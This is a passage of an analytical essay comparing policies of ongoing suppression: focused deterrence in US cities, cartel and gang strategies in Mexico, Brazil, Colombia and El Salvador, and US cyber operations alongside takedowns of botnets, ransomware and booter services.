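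Researchers have since run randomised trials. *Focused deterrence can reduce crime* (Braga, Turchan and Weisburd, 2026) updated the review to 50 evaluations and found 23 percent less crime in treated groups than in comparison groups. In the nine randomised trials, the reduction was 16 percent.

Most of those trials tested messages to individuals, without the group pressure central to the Boston method. In Cook County, Illinois, young people who attended meetings before leaving detention had 43 percent fewer arrests for violent offences than those who did not. A trial with parolees in New York State found fewer parole violations but no significant difference in violent felony arrests. In the one randomised trial with whole groups, in England's West Midlands, members of targeted organised crime groups were 35 percent less likely to be arrested. A multi-city trial in England was still at the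 interim stage in April 2026, when Brennan, McPherson and colleagues reported on it in *Another Chance Fund Focused Deterrence*.

The most detailed test of the group method comes from Baltimore, which launched it in the city's violent Western police district in January 2022. *Reducing Gun Violence at Scale* (Kapustin, Chalfin and colleagues, 2026) compared the district with similar parts of the city that did not yet have the programme. Within 18 months, shootings and homicides had fallen by about a third relative to those areas, with no sign that the violence had moved elsewhere. Police redirected their effort toward serious violent crimes, for which arrests rose by 81 percent while total arrests stayed flat.

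Baltimore's homicide rate fell by roughly 60 percent between 2022 and 2025, but homicide also fell in other cities. Kapustin and colleagues estimate that Baltimore's rate was about 25 percent lower than the record of comparable cities would predict. The measured effect in the Western district accounts for only a fifth of that difference. The programme's later expansion may explain some of the rest.

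It is unclear how much of the improvement came from deterrence. Police arrested suspected shooters at a far higher rate than before, and jailing them could have reduced shootings even if the warnings had no effect. In interviews, however, participants said they feared arrest more and had changed their routines.

A small circle of researchers also produced much of this evidence. Anthony Braga helped design Ceasefire, co-wrote its evaluation, led the reviews and is a principal investigator on the contracts supporting Baltimore's programme. Three of his Baltimore co-authors are currently paid under those contracts. RAND's independent and slightly more favourable result for High Point is somewhat reassuring, but an outside evaluation of Baltimore would be useful.

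Such a programme is difficult to sustain because its threat depends on quick responses, which require the agencies involved to keep cooperating. Baltimore had started similar programmes in 1998 and 2014, and both showed promising early reductions. Political infighting helped end the first. The second lacked stable management and adequate services, and it collapsed in the unrest after Freddie Gray died at the hands of police in 2015. In Kansas City, homicides were 40 percent lower after one month and 29 percent lower after six, but the effect was no longer statistically significant after a year.

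### Crackdowns and abandoned neighbourhoods

Lehman thinks critics give up on crackdowns too easily. A short burst of arrests can shrink a market enough for ordinary policing to control it. This applies Kleiman's logic to the number of dealers. In 1983 a task force in Lynn, Massachusetts, targeted the city's heroin market. Over the following year robberies fell by 18.5 percent and burglaries by 37.5 percent. In a randomised study in Jersey City, crackdowns with a week of follow-up reduced disorder around drug-dealing locations, though not violence.

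These cases are good evidence that crackdowns sometimes work. But a similar operation failed in Lawrence, Massachusetts, where the market was larger. Lynn's task force also stayed at work for months, and Stevens objects mainly to short crackdowns without lasting follow-up. Lehman also wants careful planning and counts High Point as a crackdown, so the two disagree less than their labels suggest. Police have a reasonable chance of closing a small market if they know nearly every dealer in it, but after a sweep through a large market, new dealers will mostly replace those arrested.

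Another objection is that tolerating drug markets abandons the people who live near them, and that the tolerated markets may end up where residents have the least influence. This is a real danger if police simply withdraw. Under harm reduction, police are supposed to deal first with the open-air markets in those neighbourhoods, many of which already have heavy policing of minor offences and poor protection from violence. In Baltimore's Western district, for example, police solved only about 8 percent of violent crimes before the programme and 10 percent with it.

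Overdoses are a harder problem for this approach. An estimated 112,000 people died of drug overdoses in the United States in 2022, far more than died in fights between dealers, and fentanyl is no less deadly when sold indoors. A drug market could therefore rank well on violence and disorder even though many of its customers die. Routine arrests don't solve this either. On the most favourable estimate Lehman cites, raising drug prices by 10 percent would have required at least 230,000 extra arrests in 2022, and regular users would probably have cut their consumption by only 3 or 4 percent. Lehman instead wants police to help users into treatment after an overdose, which is compatible with harm reduction.

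## Cartels and gangs that control territory: Mexico, Brazil, Colombia and El Salvador

Under conditional repression, the state uses more force against a criminal group when the group uses violence and less when it refrains. This resembles focused deterrence, but its targets can outgun local police and govern whole neighbourhoods. Lessing (2013) used the idea in *The Logic of Violence in Drug Wars* to explain why crackdowns on drug traffickers had different results. Over about six years, fighting between cartels and the state increased nine-fold in Mexico and fell by two thirds in Brazil.

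Under unconditional repression, the government pursues every cartel as hard as it can. A cartel therefore loses little by attacking the police, who would pursue it just as hard anyway. It may also gain, because officers who can seize a shipment can demand a bribe to let it through, and they accept a smaller one from a trafficker who might shoot them. Pablo Escobar, who led Colombia's Medellín cartel, called the officers' choice between a bribe and a bullet *plata o plomo*.

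Suppose threatening the police saves a cartel $10 million a year in bribes and costs it $5 million in weapons and gunmen. If violent and peaceful cartels face the same punishment, violence gains the cartel a net $5 million a year. A general crackdown that doubles the risk of seizure might let the police demand twice as much in bribes, so threats would save $20 million and the net gain would rise to $15 million. If the government also imposes $20 million in extra losses on any cartel that attacks the police, violence costs $25 million and saves $20 million, so the cartel does better by hiding.

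Lessing allows for one exception. If repression is severe enough, cartels lose more than they gain by fighting back, so they hide even when the state does not distinguish between them. Few governments have the capacity or the legal freedom to repress cartels that severely.

Conditional repression is politically risky because it leaves peaceful traffickers better off and exposes ministers to the charge of protecting the drug trade. In an interview with InSight Crime, a news organisation that covers organised crime in the Americas, Lessing called public distaste for the policy a bigger obstacle than the practical difficulties. His theory covers only violence against the state. About 88 percent of Mexico's drug-related homicides are among traffickers, so a policy that stopped every attack on the police would not prevent most of the killings. Lessing thinks governments could use the same threat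 to deter other conduct, but his cases don't test this.

### Mexico's war on every cartel

For most of the twentieth century, a single party, the PRI, governed Mexico, and its officials taxed the drug trade. At one marijuana plantation, federal police collected $12 a pound and rural state police $17. Traffickers had little to fear if they paid and avoided bloodshed, but they could expect swift punishment for attacking officials. When police arrested the country's leading trafficker in 1989, he neither resisted nor retaliated. Enforcement depended on how traffickers behaved, but the arrangement was a secret protection racket, so it doesn't count as a managed-threat doctrine.

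It broke down as Mexico became more democratic. Rival parties came to control the local, state and federal police, and no official could reliably promise a trafficker leniency or punishment. In December 2006 President Felipe Calderón sent in the army and promised to pursue all cartels "without distinction". Six years later, cartel violence had killed some 75,000 people, according to Lessing's book *Making Peace in Drug Wars*. Calderón's successor, Enrique Peña Nieto, quietly kept the same approach.

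### What happened after cartel leaders fell

Targeting cartel leaders was central to the president's campaign. *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico* (Calderón, Robles and colleagues, 2015) examines 18 leaders and 119 lieutenants whom the government captured or killed between December 2006 and December 2010. Because governments often strike where violence is already rising, it compares each affected municipality with a weighted average of unaffected ones whose homicides had previously followed the same path.

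In the six months after a leader was removed, homicides of men aged 15 to 39, the researchers' proxy for cartel killings, were 36.5 percent higher than in the comparison group, and homicides of everyone else were 34 percent higher. In neighbouring municipalities, homicides outside the young male group rose by about 30 percent in the following six months. This may be because local cells turn to extortion and kidnapping when nobody above them enforces discipline. Removing a lieutenant had no clear effect where it happened, but drug-related deaths rose in neighbouring municipalities with ports, airports or other transport hubs.

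These percentages represent fairly few deaths. Municipalities where the government caught or killed someone averaged about 4.5 homicides of young men a month, so a 36.5 percent increase over six months means about ten extra deaths. For 18 leaders, that is around 180 deaths, compared with tens of thousands of drug-related murders. The main estimate for leaders also comes from only 13 municipalities. These local increases can't explain most of Mexico's violence unless catching or killing a leader also destabilises the rest of the cartel's territory.

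Lindo and Padilla-Romo (2015), in *Kingpin Approaches to Fighting Crime and Community Violence*, looked for this wider effect by mapping where each cartel operated. They found a large and sustained rise in homicides where a kingpin was captured, estimated in the 2018 published version at about 80 percent for at least a year. Homicides also rose, but by less, in other municipalities where the same cartel was present. According to a Cato Institute brief on the study, the effect was concentrated among working-age men, and the first major drug-war operations did not themselves increase homicides.

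Dell (2015), in *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War*, used mayoral elections instead of captures to study the crackdown's effects. The president's party, the PAN, led the crackdown, so towns with PAN mayors were likely to see more of it. Dell compared towns where a PAN candidate narrowly won with towns where one narrowly lost, since chance largely decides very close elections. Drug-related violence increased substantially after PAN victories. In an earlier draft, Dell estimated that the monthly chance of a drug-related killing was about 8 percentage points higher in towns the PAN had narrowly won. Rival traffickers seemed to be trying to take over from groups that the crackdown had weakened, and some drug traffic shifted to other routes.

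*How Does Leadership Decapitation Affect Violence?* argues that losing a leader should weaken a criminal group and reduce violence for a while, before the group fragments and newer groups emerge. It disagrees with the other studies more about the first months than about the eventual result. Studies using three different methods found more violence after the state weakened a cartel, which is fairly strong evidence. This pattern also suggests why research on terrorist leaders is a poor guide here. When a cartel collapses, its smuggling routes and customers remain worth fighting over.

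### Recruitment and arrests

In *Reducing cartel recruitment is the only way to lower violence in Mexico*, published in *Science* in 2023, Rafael Prieto-Curiel and two co-authors modeled the size of Mexico's cartels. In the model, cartels grow by recruiting and shrink through arrests, killings by rivals and saturation, which makes it harder for very large groups to keep growing. The researchers fitted the model to a decade of data on homicides, missing people and imprisonment. According to the Complexity Science Hub, the Vienna institute where Prieto-Curiel works, they estimated that cartels had 160,000 to 185,000 members by 2022 and needed 350 to 370 recruits a week to avoid collapse. That is nearly 19,000 recruits a year, or about 11 percent of the membership.

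The researchers compared the existing trend with the effects of halving cartel recruitment and of doubling the rate at which the state imprisons members. They concluded that less recruitment would substantially reduce violence, while more imprisonment would be followed by more homicides and more cartel members. Even with no recruitment, violence would take three years to fall to its 2012 level, which was already high.

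Rojas (2023), in *Reducing cartel recruitment and upholding the rule of law*, objects to the word "only" and argues that Mexico needs both to arrest cartel members and to reduce recruitment. This seems right. Arrests could still be useful even if doubling them would not stop cartels from growing. They are also easier, because police know how to arrest people and nobody has shown how to halve recruitment nationwide. *Modeling cartel size to inform violence reduction in Mexico*, a commentary that *Science* printed alongside the model, describes estimating cartel size as an important task. But no one can count cartel members directly, so the totals depend on assumptions about how many of the dead, missing and imprisoned belonged to cartels.

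Prieto-Curiel has since moved a little towards a mixed policy. *Reducing Cartel Violence* (Prieto-Curiel, Grass and colleagues, 2025) treats the problem as a choice between social and security spending. In an interview with AS/COA, an organisation that promotes debate on the Americas, Prieto-Curiel recommended social and rehabilitation programmes along with penalties for joining a cartel.

### The leaders who fell from 2024 to 2026

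The two most powerful cartels recently lost their leaders, with very different results. In July 2024 the sons of Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán kidnapped Ismael Zambada, a founder of the Sinaloa Cartel, and flew him to the United States, where police arrested him. The cartel split into two factions, which were still at war in November 2026. *Mexico's most powerful cartels adapt* (Verza 2026) reports that about 23 percent of Mexico's troops are now in Sinaloa state. The troops have arrested hundreds of people from both factions, and the factions have replaced them with younger and younger recruits, as the recruitment model would predict.

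In early 2026 the Mexican army killed Nemesio Oseguera, known as El Mencho, who led the Jalisco New Generation Cartel (CJNG). His followers launched attacks across 20 states, and over 70 people died, but the violence ended within days. Two months later Mexico arrested one of the two likely successors, and the other, Oseguera's stepson, took over without an internal war.

After losing leaders, the Sinaloa Cartel, a confederation, broke apart, while the more hierarchical CJNG held together. Calderón and colleagues had instead expected centralised groups to be more vulnerable than loose ones to losing a leader. Two cases can't settle the question, and Zambada's fall began with a betrayal by his partner's sons. That betrayal would have been a reason for war even if he had escaped. Mexico may also have helped CJNG avoid a succession fight by arresting one of the contenders.

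CJNG has benefited from its rival's weakness. By September 2026 it was fighting Zambada's old faction in Zacatecas, where someone set off a car bomb (Horrell, *Violence in Zacatecas, Mexico Surges as CJNG and Mayiza Clash*, 2026). In November special forces captured Fausto Isidro Meza Flores, who ran his own trafficking group in northern Sinaloa. The violence that followed killed 11 people (Associated Press, *11 killed in burst of violence in northern Mexico*, 2026).

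Homicides have nevertheless declined under President Claudia Sheinbaum, who took office in October 2024, so leadership strikes don't always push the national total up. Disappearances and extortion have not declined, and some of the missing are probably dead, which makes the improvement hard to measure. Vanda Felbab-Brown of the Brookings Institution told Verza that it was too early to judge the strategy but welcomed its growing focus on the cartels' middle ranks. The 2015 finding that removing lieutenants caused less violence locally gives her some support. But the campaign still looks mostly unconditional. Washington lists both cartels as terrorist organisations, and neither government has offered a cartel lighter treatment in return for restraint.

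### Pacification in Rio de Janeiro

Armed drug factions control many of Rio's favelas, the city's poor informal neighbourhoods. For decades police raided them with little regard for whether suspects resisted, and in 2007 they killed a record 1,330 people in what they reported as armed confrontations. In a small experiment in 2001, a police unit had instead stayed in a handful of favelas and left traffickers alone if they didn't carry guns openly, sell drugs near schools or employ children. Homicides there fell to zero in the first year. In 2003 a hard-liner replaced the unit's commander, and both the police and the traffickers started shooting again.

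From 2008 the state government tried this on a much larger scale, under the name Pacification. It announced each occupation in advance, so traffickers could flee or put away their guns, and then set up a permanent Pacifying Police Unit (UPP). The officers put preventing violence ahead of stopping drug sales. When reporters confronted the state's security secretary, José Beltrame, with footage of dealing in an occupied favela, he replied that nobody in the footage appeared armed. Pacification was unusually close to an open managed-threat doctrine for organised crime.

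In November 2010, 2,700 police and soldiers prepared to enter the Alemão favelas, where around 1,000 traffickers had gathered. Commanders expected a bloodbath, but the operation took a few hours and three people died. Lessing thinks the traffickers changed their behaviour because hiding had become safer. Others credit the new officers' better relations with residents, but Lessing points out that the change came while shock troops still occupied many of the favelas, before trust could develop. The size of the force probably helped too.

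*Killing in the Slums* (2020), by Beatriz Magaloni and two co-authors, found that the results of police moving in varied by favela, depending on whether the group in charge had fought the police or colluded with them, how it treated residents and whether it had rivals nearby. A faction that abused residents leaves different problems behind than one that kept order for them.

Pacification's early success created demand for more units, and the programme then expanded faster than the state could train officers to staff them properly. Boston's planners had faced the same limit on how many places police could credibly threaten at once. From 2013 traffickers in the larger occupied favelas began fighting again, and police abuses undermined public support. In October 2025 about 2,500 police raided Alemão and the neighbouring Penha favelas, and more than 120 people died, compared with three when a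 force of similar size took Alemão in 2010.

### Colombia and the Medellín experiment

Colombia also moved between the two approaches. A general crackdown in the 1980s led Escobar to wage a campaign of bombings and assassinations against the state. From 1990, President César Gaviria offered leniency to traffickers who surrendered, and Escobar's violence subsided until he escaped from prison. After his death in 1993, the authorities concentrated on the most prominent and troublesome traffickers. A former American drug enforcement official described this to Lessing as "mowing the lawn", according to InSight Crime. This approach, unlike Israel's operations in Gaza, gave the remaining traffickers a reason to stay quiet, because the least conspicuous were the safest.

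Medellín, Escobar's old city, still has hundreds of gangs, many of which settle disputes, punish thieves and charge residents for protection. Officials often assume that gangs govern because the state is absent. Christopher Blattman and three colleagues, including Lessing, tested this assumption in *Gang Rule*, published from 2021. The city chose 80 neighbourhoods and, in a random half of them, increased its non-police street staff about tenfold for two years. The staff helped residents get services and resolve disputes.

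Gang rule did not decline. A companion paper on the same experiment found that residents' opinion of the city improved only where the government had already been fairly strong. Where the government had been weakest, the city struggled to deliver what its staff had promised.

The researchers also examined a longer natural experiment. In 1987 the city redrew its internal borders, which left some blocks closer to state security services than similar blocks nearby. Three decades later, gangs on the closer blocks governed more, mainly where there was more drug money to protect. Gang leaders said in interviews that an orderly neighbourhood gives residents less reason to call the police. State presence can therefore increase a gang's incentive to govern.

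Services may still be useful despite these results. The randomised trial was short and added no police, and the border comparison can't show what a much stronger state would achieve. But to displace gangs, a city probably has to make governing less profitable for them as well as offer residents an alternative.

### El Salvador's attempt at elimination

El Salvador's government bargained with the gangs before it tried to eliminate them. In March 2012 it moved imprisoned leaders of the two main gangs, MS-13 and Barrio 18, to less restrictive prisons, and the leaders ordered their members to stop killing. Homicides fell by about 40 percent, but extortion continued. The truce was unpopular and collapsed in 2014, and 2015 was the country's deadliest year in decades.

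| Year | Homicides (official, rounded) | Policy at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 4,400 | Before the truce |
| 2013 | 2,500 | Truce |
| 2015 | 6,700 | After the truce collapsed |
| 2019 | 2,400 | President Nayib Bukele takes office |
| 2021 | 1,150 | Last full year before the state of exception |
| 2022 | 500 | State of exception from March |
| 2024 | 115 | State of exception |

A truce resembles conditional repression because both reward restraint. But gangs that receive concessions for killing less can demand more by threatening to kill again. Something similar may have happened under Bukele. In December 2021 the US Treasury accused his officials of secretly negotiating with gang leaders, which he denied. In late March 2022 gangs killed 87 people in three days, and the legislature declared a state of exception that suspended several constitutional rights and made mass arrests easier.

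By September 2026 police and soldiers in El Salvador had made more than 93,000 arrests, equal to about 1.5 percent of the population, according to La Prensa's *Prorrogan el régimen de excepción que suma más de 93,000 arrestos* (2026). An equivalent campaign in Mexico would mean arresting around two million people, more than ten times the estimated membership of its cartels. Salvadoran gangs were also poorer and more lightly armed than Mexican cartels and lived mainly on extortion. El Salvador comes close to Lessing's exception, in which repression is so heavy that fighting back is pointless even though the state makes no distinctions.

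Critics point out that the official homicide count leaves out suspects killed by security forces and has excluded some bodies found in hidden graves. Separately, Amnesty International has counted 470 deaths in custody since 2022, or roughly 110 a year (Mateos 2026, *Amnistía Internacional denuncia crímenes de lesa humanidad bajo el régimen de excepción*). Some of these deaths had natural causes, but adding all 110 to the 2024 homicide total would nearly double it and still leave it about 80 percent below the 2021 total. The decline is therefore probably real, even if the exact rate is unreliable. But more than four fifths of the fall since 2015 came before the state of exception, so mass detention can't explain all of it.

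Many of those arrested probably had little or nothing to do with gangs. Bukele acknowledged in 2024 that the authorities had released about 8,000 innocent people. Amnesty alleges that the campaign has involved crimes against humanity. Human Rights Watch's *El Salvador* (2026) reports that since early 2026 courts have convicted people in mass trials of hundreds of defendants, on weak evidence and with no real chance to defend themselves.

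It is uncertain whether the gangs would return if the prisoners were released. Mass detention removed members much faster than the gangs could recruit, and it broke the control of neighbourhoods that gave them their income. Having lost their territory, revenue and supply of recruits, the gangs might not recover even if many members went free. But MS-13 and Barrio 18 survived earlier crackdowns by organising inside prisons, and tens of thousands of men with criminal records and few prospects would be easy to recruit. The government could learn more by releasing low-risk detainees in stages and watching whether extortion resumes, but long sentences from mass trials make staged release less likely.

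El Salvador's legislature has approved a 57th extension of the state of exception, to 27 December 2026, according to Diario Co Latino's *Salvadoreños vivirán otra Navidad bajo el régimen de excepción* (2026). The gangs are defeated only if the state can stop putting pressure on them, which El Salvador has not yet tried.

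## Military cyber operations and takedowns of criminal networks online

Many of the hackers who attack Western countries work from Russia, China, Iran or North Korea, so Western governments cannot jail them the way El Salvador jailed the gang members on its territory. Governments can still interfere with the hackers' servers, accounts and software. Since 2018 the US military has done so under a doctrine called persistent engagement, which means continuous contact with adversaries in cyberspace. The doctrine resembles a managed-threat doctrine because it has no end point, although the United States has never said how much hacking it would tolerate.

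### Why Cyber Command changed course in 2018

US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations on computer networks, began work in 2010. For most of its first eight years, American policy was to deter serious attacks by threatening to retaliate, and to carry out few operations. Those operations usually needed the agreement of several agencies.

The threat of an armed response may have helped prevent a catastrophe, but it did little about smaller attacks. According to Carnegie Endowment's *New Paradigm for Cyber Competition* (2022), adversaries ran long campaigns to spy, steal and spread disinformation, and kept the damage below the level that would justify such a response. For instance, Chinese hackers took the personal records of more than 20 million people from the U.S. government's personnel office, and Russian hackers stole and leaked Democratic Party emails during the 2016 election.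 The Chinese and Russian governments presumably knew that the United States would not start a war over either attack.

US Cyber Command's 2018 vision statement, *Achieve and Maintain Cyberspace Superiority*, proposed seizing the initiative instead of relying on threats. Constant operations would create friction for adversaries, make them move resources to defence and erode their belief that attacking the United States was worthwhile. This last aim resembles cumulative deterrence.

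The Defense Department's September 2018 strategy added the idea of "defend forward", which means disrupting hostile cyber activity at its source, outside one's own networks. That year President Trump also made it easier for commanders to approve operations, and Congress confirmed that secret cyber operations were a normal military activity.

### Cyber persistence theory

The scholars Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett supplied the theory behind the doctrine and set it out in their 2022 book, *Cyber Persistence Theory*. All three had worked for or with the Pentagon, so their support isn't fully independent evidence for the doctrine.

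A paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, argues that because computer networks are connected, states are in constant contact with every other actor, whereas armies meet only occasionally. Deterrence relies on threats about things that haven't happened yet, so it suits nuclear weapons, which nobody has used in war since 1945, but not espionage and theft that happen every day.

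Small gains accumulate. Suppose a rival runs one campaign a month, and each reduces a country's remaining technological lead by 1 percent. No single month's loss would justify a war, but after five years the country would have lost 45 percent of its lead.

The theory's third claim is that advantage goes to whoever holds the initiative. Software changes constantly, and every change can create new weaknesses. A defender who only repairs them is always responding to the attacker's last move. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2021), in *Initiative Persistence as the Central Approach for US Cyber Strategy*, therefore call better defence necessary but not sufficient. A state also has to keep finding and disrupting its adversaries' operations, so that those adversaries spend time on repairs too.

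Persistence theorists, unlike the planners of Israel's operations in Gaza, don't expect force to win periods of quiet. SMA's *How strategy must align* (2023), a set of slides for a Pentagon research programme, says "You can not attrite for security". On this view, a successful defence today barely reduces an adversary's overall capacity, so the benefit lasts only as long as the pressure continues. If that is right, a pause of a few months would be much more damaging in cyberspace than it was in Gaza.

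Proponents of persistent engagement expect some stability in the long run. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2018), in *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining*, argue that rivals can work out the limits of acceptable behaviour by acting and reacting, without a treaty. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, gives the example of North Korea, which steals currency to get around sanctions. The United States tries to stop these thefts, but both countries seem to have tacitly agreed not to manipulate a currency itself, which could damage the whole financial system.

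The example is weak because North Korea wants the money it steals to keep its value, which gives it a reason for restraint even without a bargain. Israeli analysts misread Hamas's restraint in a similar way.

### What the command does in practice

On the day of the 2018 midterm elections, Cyber Command reportedly cut off internet access for the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that had spread propaganda during the 2016 campaign. The interruption was brief, and nobody expected it to close the company. It may have worried the staff and kept them busy on a day when rumours could have done the most harm.

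U.S. Cyber Command's best documented activity is the "hunt forward" mission, in which a foreign government invites an American team to search its networks for intruders alongside local staff. The host learns what is on its systems, and the Americans see malware that might later appear on networks at home. They often share samples with security companies, whose products can then block it. One team was in Ukraine shortly before the Russian invasion of February 2022. According to the command's testimony to Congress, it sent teams on 22 such missions to 17 countries in 2023.

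Military cyber operations look useful, but outsiders can't tell how much hacking they prevent. Criminal networks are easier to study. They need customers or victims, so researchers can often see when a group stops operating and when it returns.

### Four takedowns and what came back

A takedown is the coordinated seizure or disabling of an online criminal network's servers, domains or accounts. The table covers three takedowns of single networks and the first phase of a longer campaign.

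| Takedown | What the authorities took or disabled | First clear return | Later activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrickBot, October 2020 | 120 of 128 known servers | Within about three months | Most common malware worldwide by May 2021 |
| Emotet, January 2021 | Several hundred servers | 10 months | Most common again by January 2022; quiet from spring 2023 |
| LockBit, February 2024 | 34 servers and over 200 cryptocurrency accounts | 5 days | Fewer attacks and partners; new version in September 2025 |
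| Operation Endgame, May 2024 | Over 100 servers and 2,000 domains | About 5 months for one target, Bumblebee | Police targeted Bumblebee again in May 2025 |

TrickBot was a botnet, a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely. It included at least a million machines, and criminals often used it to deliver ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. American officials feared an attack on systems used in the November 2020 election. Cyber Command reportedly interfered with the botnet that September and October, and Microsoft separately used court orders to disable its servers. When the criminals added 59 new servers, Microsoft and its partners disabled all but one.

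Officials told reporters that they didn't expect to destroy TrickBot permanently. If the aim was to keep the criminals busy until the election, the operation probably succeeded, since no serious ransomware attack disrupted the vote. But other victims were still exposed. In late October, American agencies warned hospitals of an imminent wave of ransomware from criminals who used TrickBot and a related program.

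Emotet was a botnet that rented out access to infected computers. Police from eight countries took over its servers from the inside in January 2021, and in April German police used this control to remove the program from victims' machines. The removal targeted the criminals' main capacity, their stock of infected computers, which takes longer to rebuild than servers. Emotet was inactive for ten months, until its operators rebuilt it by installing it on computers already infected by TrickBot, another botnet that had survived a partial disruption.

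LockBit leased ransomware to other criminals, called affiliates, for a share of the ransoms. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA), which led the operation against LockBit with the FBI, estimated that the group had been responsible for a quarter of the world's ransomware attacks. LockBit had a new website within days of the takedown. But police had also attacked its reputation by publishing details about the affiliates on LockBit's own site and showing that the group had kept stolen data after victims paid to have it deleted. In May 2024 the NCA named the alleged leader, a Russian, and reported that active affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69 and that LockBit's monthly attacks in Britain were down by 73 percent.

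The NCA was judging its own operation, so a sceptic might discount its figures a little, but other evidence is consistent with them. Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency, estimated that ransomware payments worldwide fell by 35 percent in 2024, to about $814 million. The disruption of LockBit can explain only part of this fall, since another large group collapsed in the same months. Some activity was also displaced to a new group, RansomHub, which recruited affiliates from both and became one of the most active groups within the year.

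Operation Endgame, which the EU police agency Europol coordinates, simultaneously targets many suppliers of programs that open the way for ransomware, so that a criminal who loses one supplier can't simply turn to another. A second phase in May 2025 disabled about 300 servers, and a third in November 2025 disabled more than 1,000. Bumblebee and TrickBot were among the targets in 2024 and again in 2025. DanaBot, a target in May 2025, was back six months later. Endgame is therefore a broader form of repeated suppression, with no end date. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much ransomware it has prevented.

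### Services that sell denial-of-service attacks

The most careful measurements concern denial-of-service attacks, a much cheaper crime in which the attacker floods a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks, often for a few dollars a month, to customers who include teenagers trying to disrupt school exams or beat opponents at online games.

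In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 booter websites, which sell DDoS attacks. For *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), Kopp, Santanna and colleagues bought attacks on their own equipment to learn what the traffic looked like. They then examined five months of traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers. Attack traffic fell only temporarily after the seizures, and one booter quickly reopened at a new address.

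Police tried again on a larger scale four years later, working with researchers led from the University of Cambridge. On 14 December 2022 the authorities seized the domains of 48 booters, about half of those operating. On 5 May 2023 they seized the domains of 11 booters, nine of which had also lost domains in the first wave. The researchers hosted the police warning page shown at the seized domains, so they could count the people who still visited.

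Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, found that 25 of the 48 booters taken down in the first wave came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 in the second wave came back, half within 42 hours. Operators had become better prepared by the second wave, when the nine booters that police took down twice typically reopened an hour after registering a new domain.

Sites that reopened under new domains attracted 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than before. But the number of attacks recovered within about six weeks. Two booters that together reported more than half of all attacks had survived both waves of police takedowns, and new small ones appeared. Some customers may also have moved to other kinds of attack.

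Vu and colleagues checked the first wave against four datasets. Two came from honeypots, decoy computers that record attempts to misuse them. The other two came from the security company Netscout and the booters' own published counts. The final column gives the study's regression estimates, which allow for trend and season, as percentages.

| Data | Weekly attacks before | Weekly attacks after | Estimated fall |
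|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge honeypots | 45,000 | 25,000 | 39% |
| AmpPot honeypots | 80,000 | 40,000 | 43% |
| Netscout, attack types typical of booters | 100,000 | 70,000 | 16% |
| Booters' own counts | 55 million | 45 million | 13% |

These falls may overstate the effect of the seizures, because attacks often drop around Christmas. The same method finds a fall of 37 percent in the Cambridge data and 18 percent in the Netscout data at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. The other two datasets show no significant fall that year, so the seizures probably had some effect, but Vu and colleagues treat the measured effect as an upper limit. The second wave of seizures had no clear effect in any dataset.

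Demand for attacks limits the market, so it stops growing once it returns to its old size after a takedown. The simple model of cutting and regrowth leaves out this limit, and implies that a market that recovers from a 40 percent cut in six weeks would grow about 80-fold in a year if left alone. If recovery is steady and every wave of takedowns is equally effective, a wave every six weeks would keep attacks about 20 percent below normal on average. At the actual interval of nearly five months, the average reduction would be about 6 percent.

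Deterring customers may be cheaper than taking down services. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning people in Britain that booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, were illegal. Attacks on British targets stayed flat while attacks elsewhere kept rising, but the benefit disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped. Before the 2022 seizures, the NCA also set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered. They drew only about 7,000 visits in two months, but forum users became more afraid of arrest than they had been five years earlier. Some operators left the business, including one who offered his source code for sale.

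Vu and colleagues conclude that repeated action won't stop committed operators but can make booters less reliable and harder to find. They would consider it a success if denial-of-service attacks became a crime committed by a few skilled people instead of a mass market. This goal is reasonable and much like harm reduction in drug policing, but the six-week recovery suggests that police hadn't reached it by mid-2023.

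### Escalation, measurement and allies

Jason Healey, a scholar of cyber conflict and former White House official, accepted the 2018 assessment of the problem but feared the effects of the proposed solution. In *Triggering the New Forever War, in Cyberspace*, he worried that two sides both trying to hold the initiative would keep provoking each other, with each seeing its own operations as a response to the other's.

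*The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (Healey and Jervis, 2020) suggests that the danger of cyber operations depends on circumstances. In calm periods they can ease tensions, because a government can hit back without killing anyone. In an acute crisis they become dangerous, because they work best as a surprise and a government that already expects war has a reason to use them first.

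Defenders of the doctrine can point out that cyber operations haven't led to conventional war. The research that War on the Rocks reviews attributes this partly to the operations' limited effects and partly to restraint by states. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2019) also apply their idea of tacit bargaining only to competition short of armed conflict, and favour explicit negotiation about war itself. The record so far is evidence against the idea that routine operations quickly escalate, but it is a much weaker guide to a crisis over Taiwan, for example, in which both sides might already be inside each other's power grids.

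The doctrine's bigger weakness is that its results are poorly measured. The Defense Department's *'Persistent Engagement' Strategy Paying Dividends, Cybercom General Says* is typical of the official evidence, which consists largely of commanders' assurances and mission counts. Mission counts measure the command's activity, and they would rise whether the doctrine was working or failing.

The Chinese group Volt Typhoon is a hard case for the doctrine. In February 2024 American agencies reported that it had kept access to some critical infrastructure networks for at least five years, most of the period since the United States adopted persistent engagement. Supporters could answer that most of these networks were private and hunting abroad was never meant to protect all of them, or that the situation would have been worse without the doctrine. Both replies may be true, but without a criterion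 for success set in advance, supporters could give them after almost any outcome.

Healey and Snyder (2026), in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, remain sceptical after eight years. They think disruption may burden adversaries but is unlikely to produce the long-term stability the command promised. The evidence from takedowns supports both points, but it concerns criminals. A state intelligence service has more money and less fear of arrest, so disruption would probably affect it less.

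These operations also burden allies. Hackers rent servers all over the world, so disrupting them at the source can mean acting on a computer in Germany or the Netherlands. When Cyber Command attacked the Islamic State's online propaganda in 2016, American officials argued over whether to warn the countries that hosted it. A warning could leak, but acting without one could anger a friendly government whose police may be watching the same server. Hunt forward missions avoid the problem of consent because the host invites the team, but the host must still let a foreign military see its networks and trust it not to use what it learns for spying.

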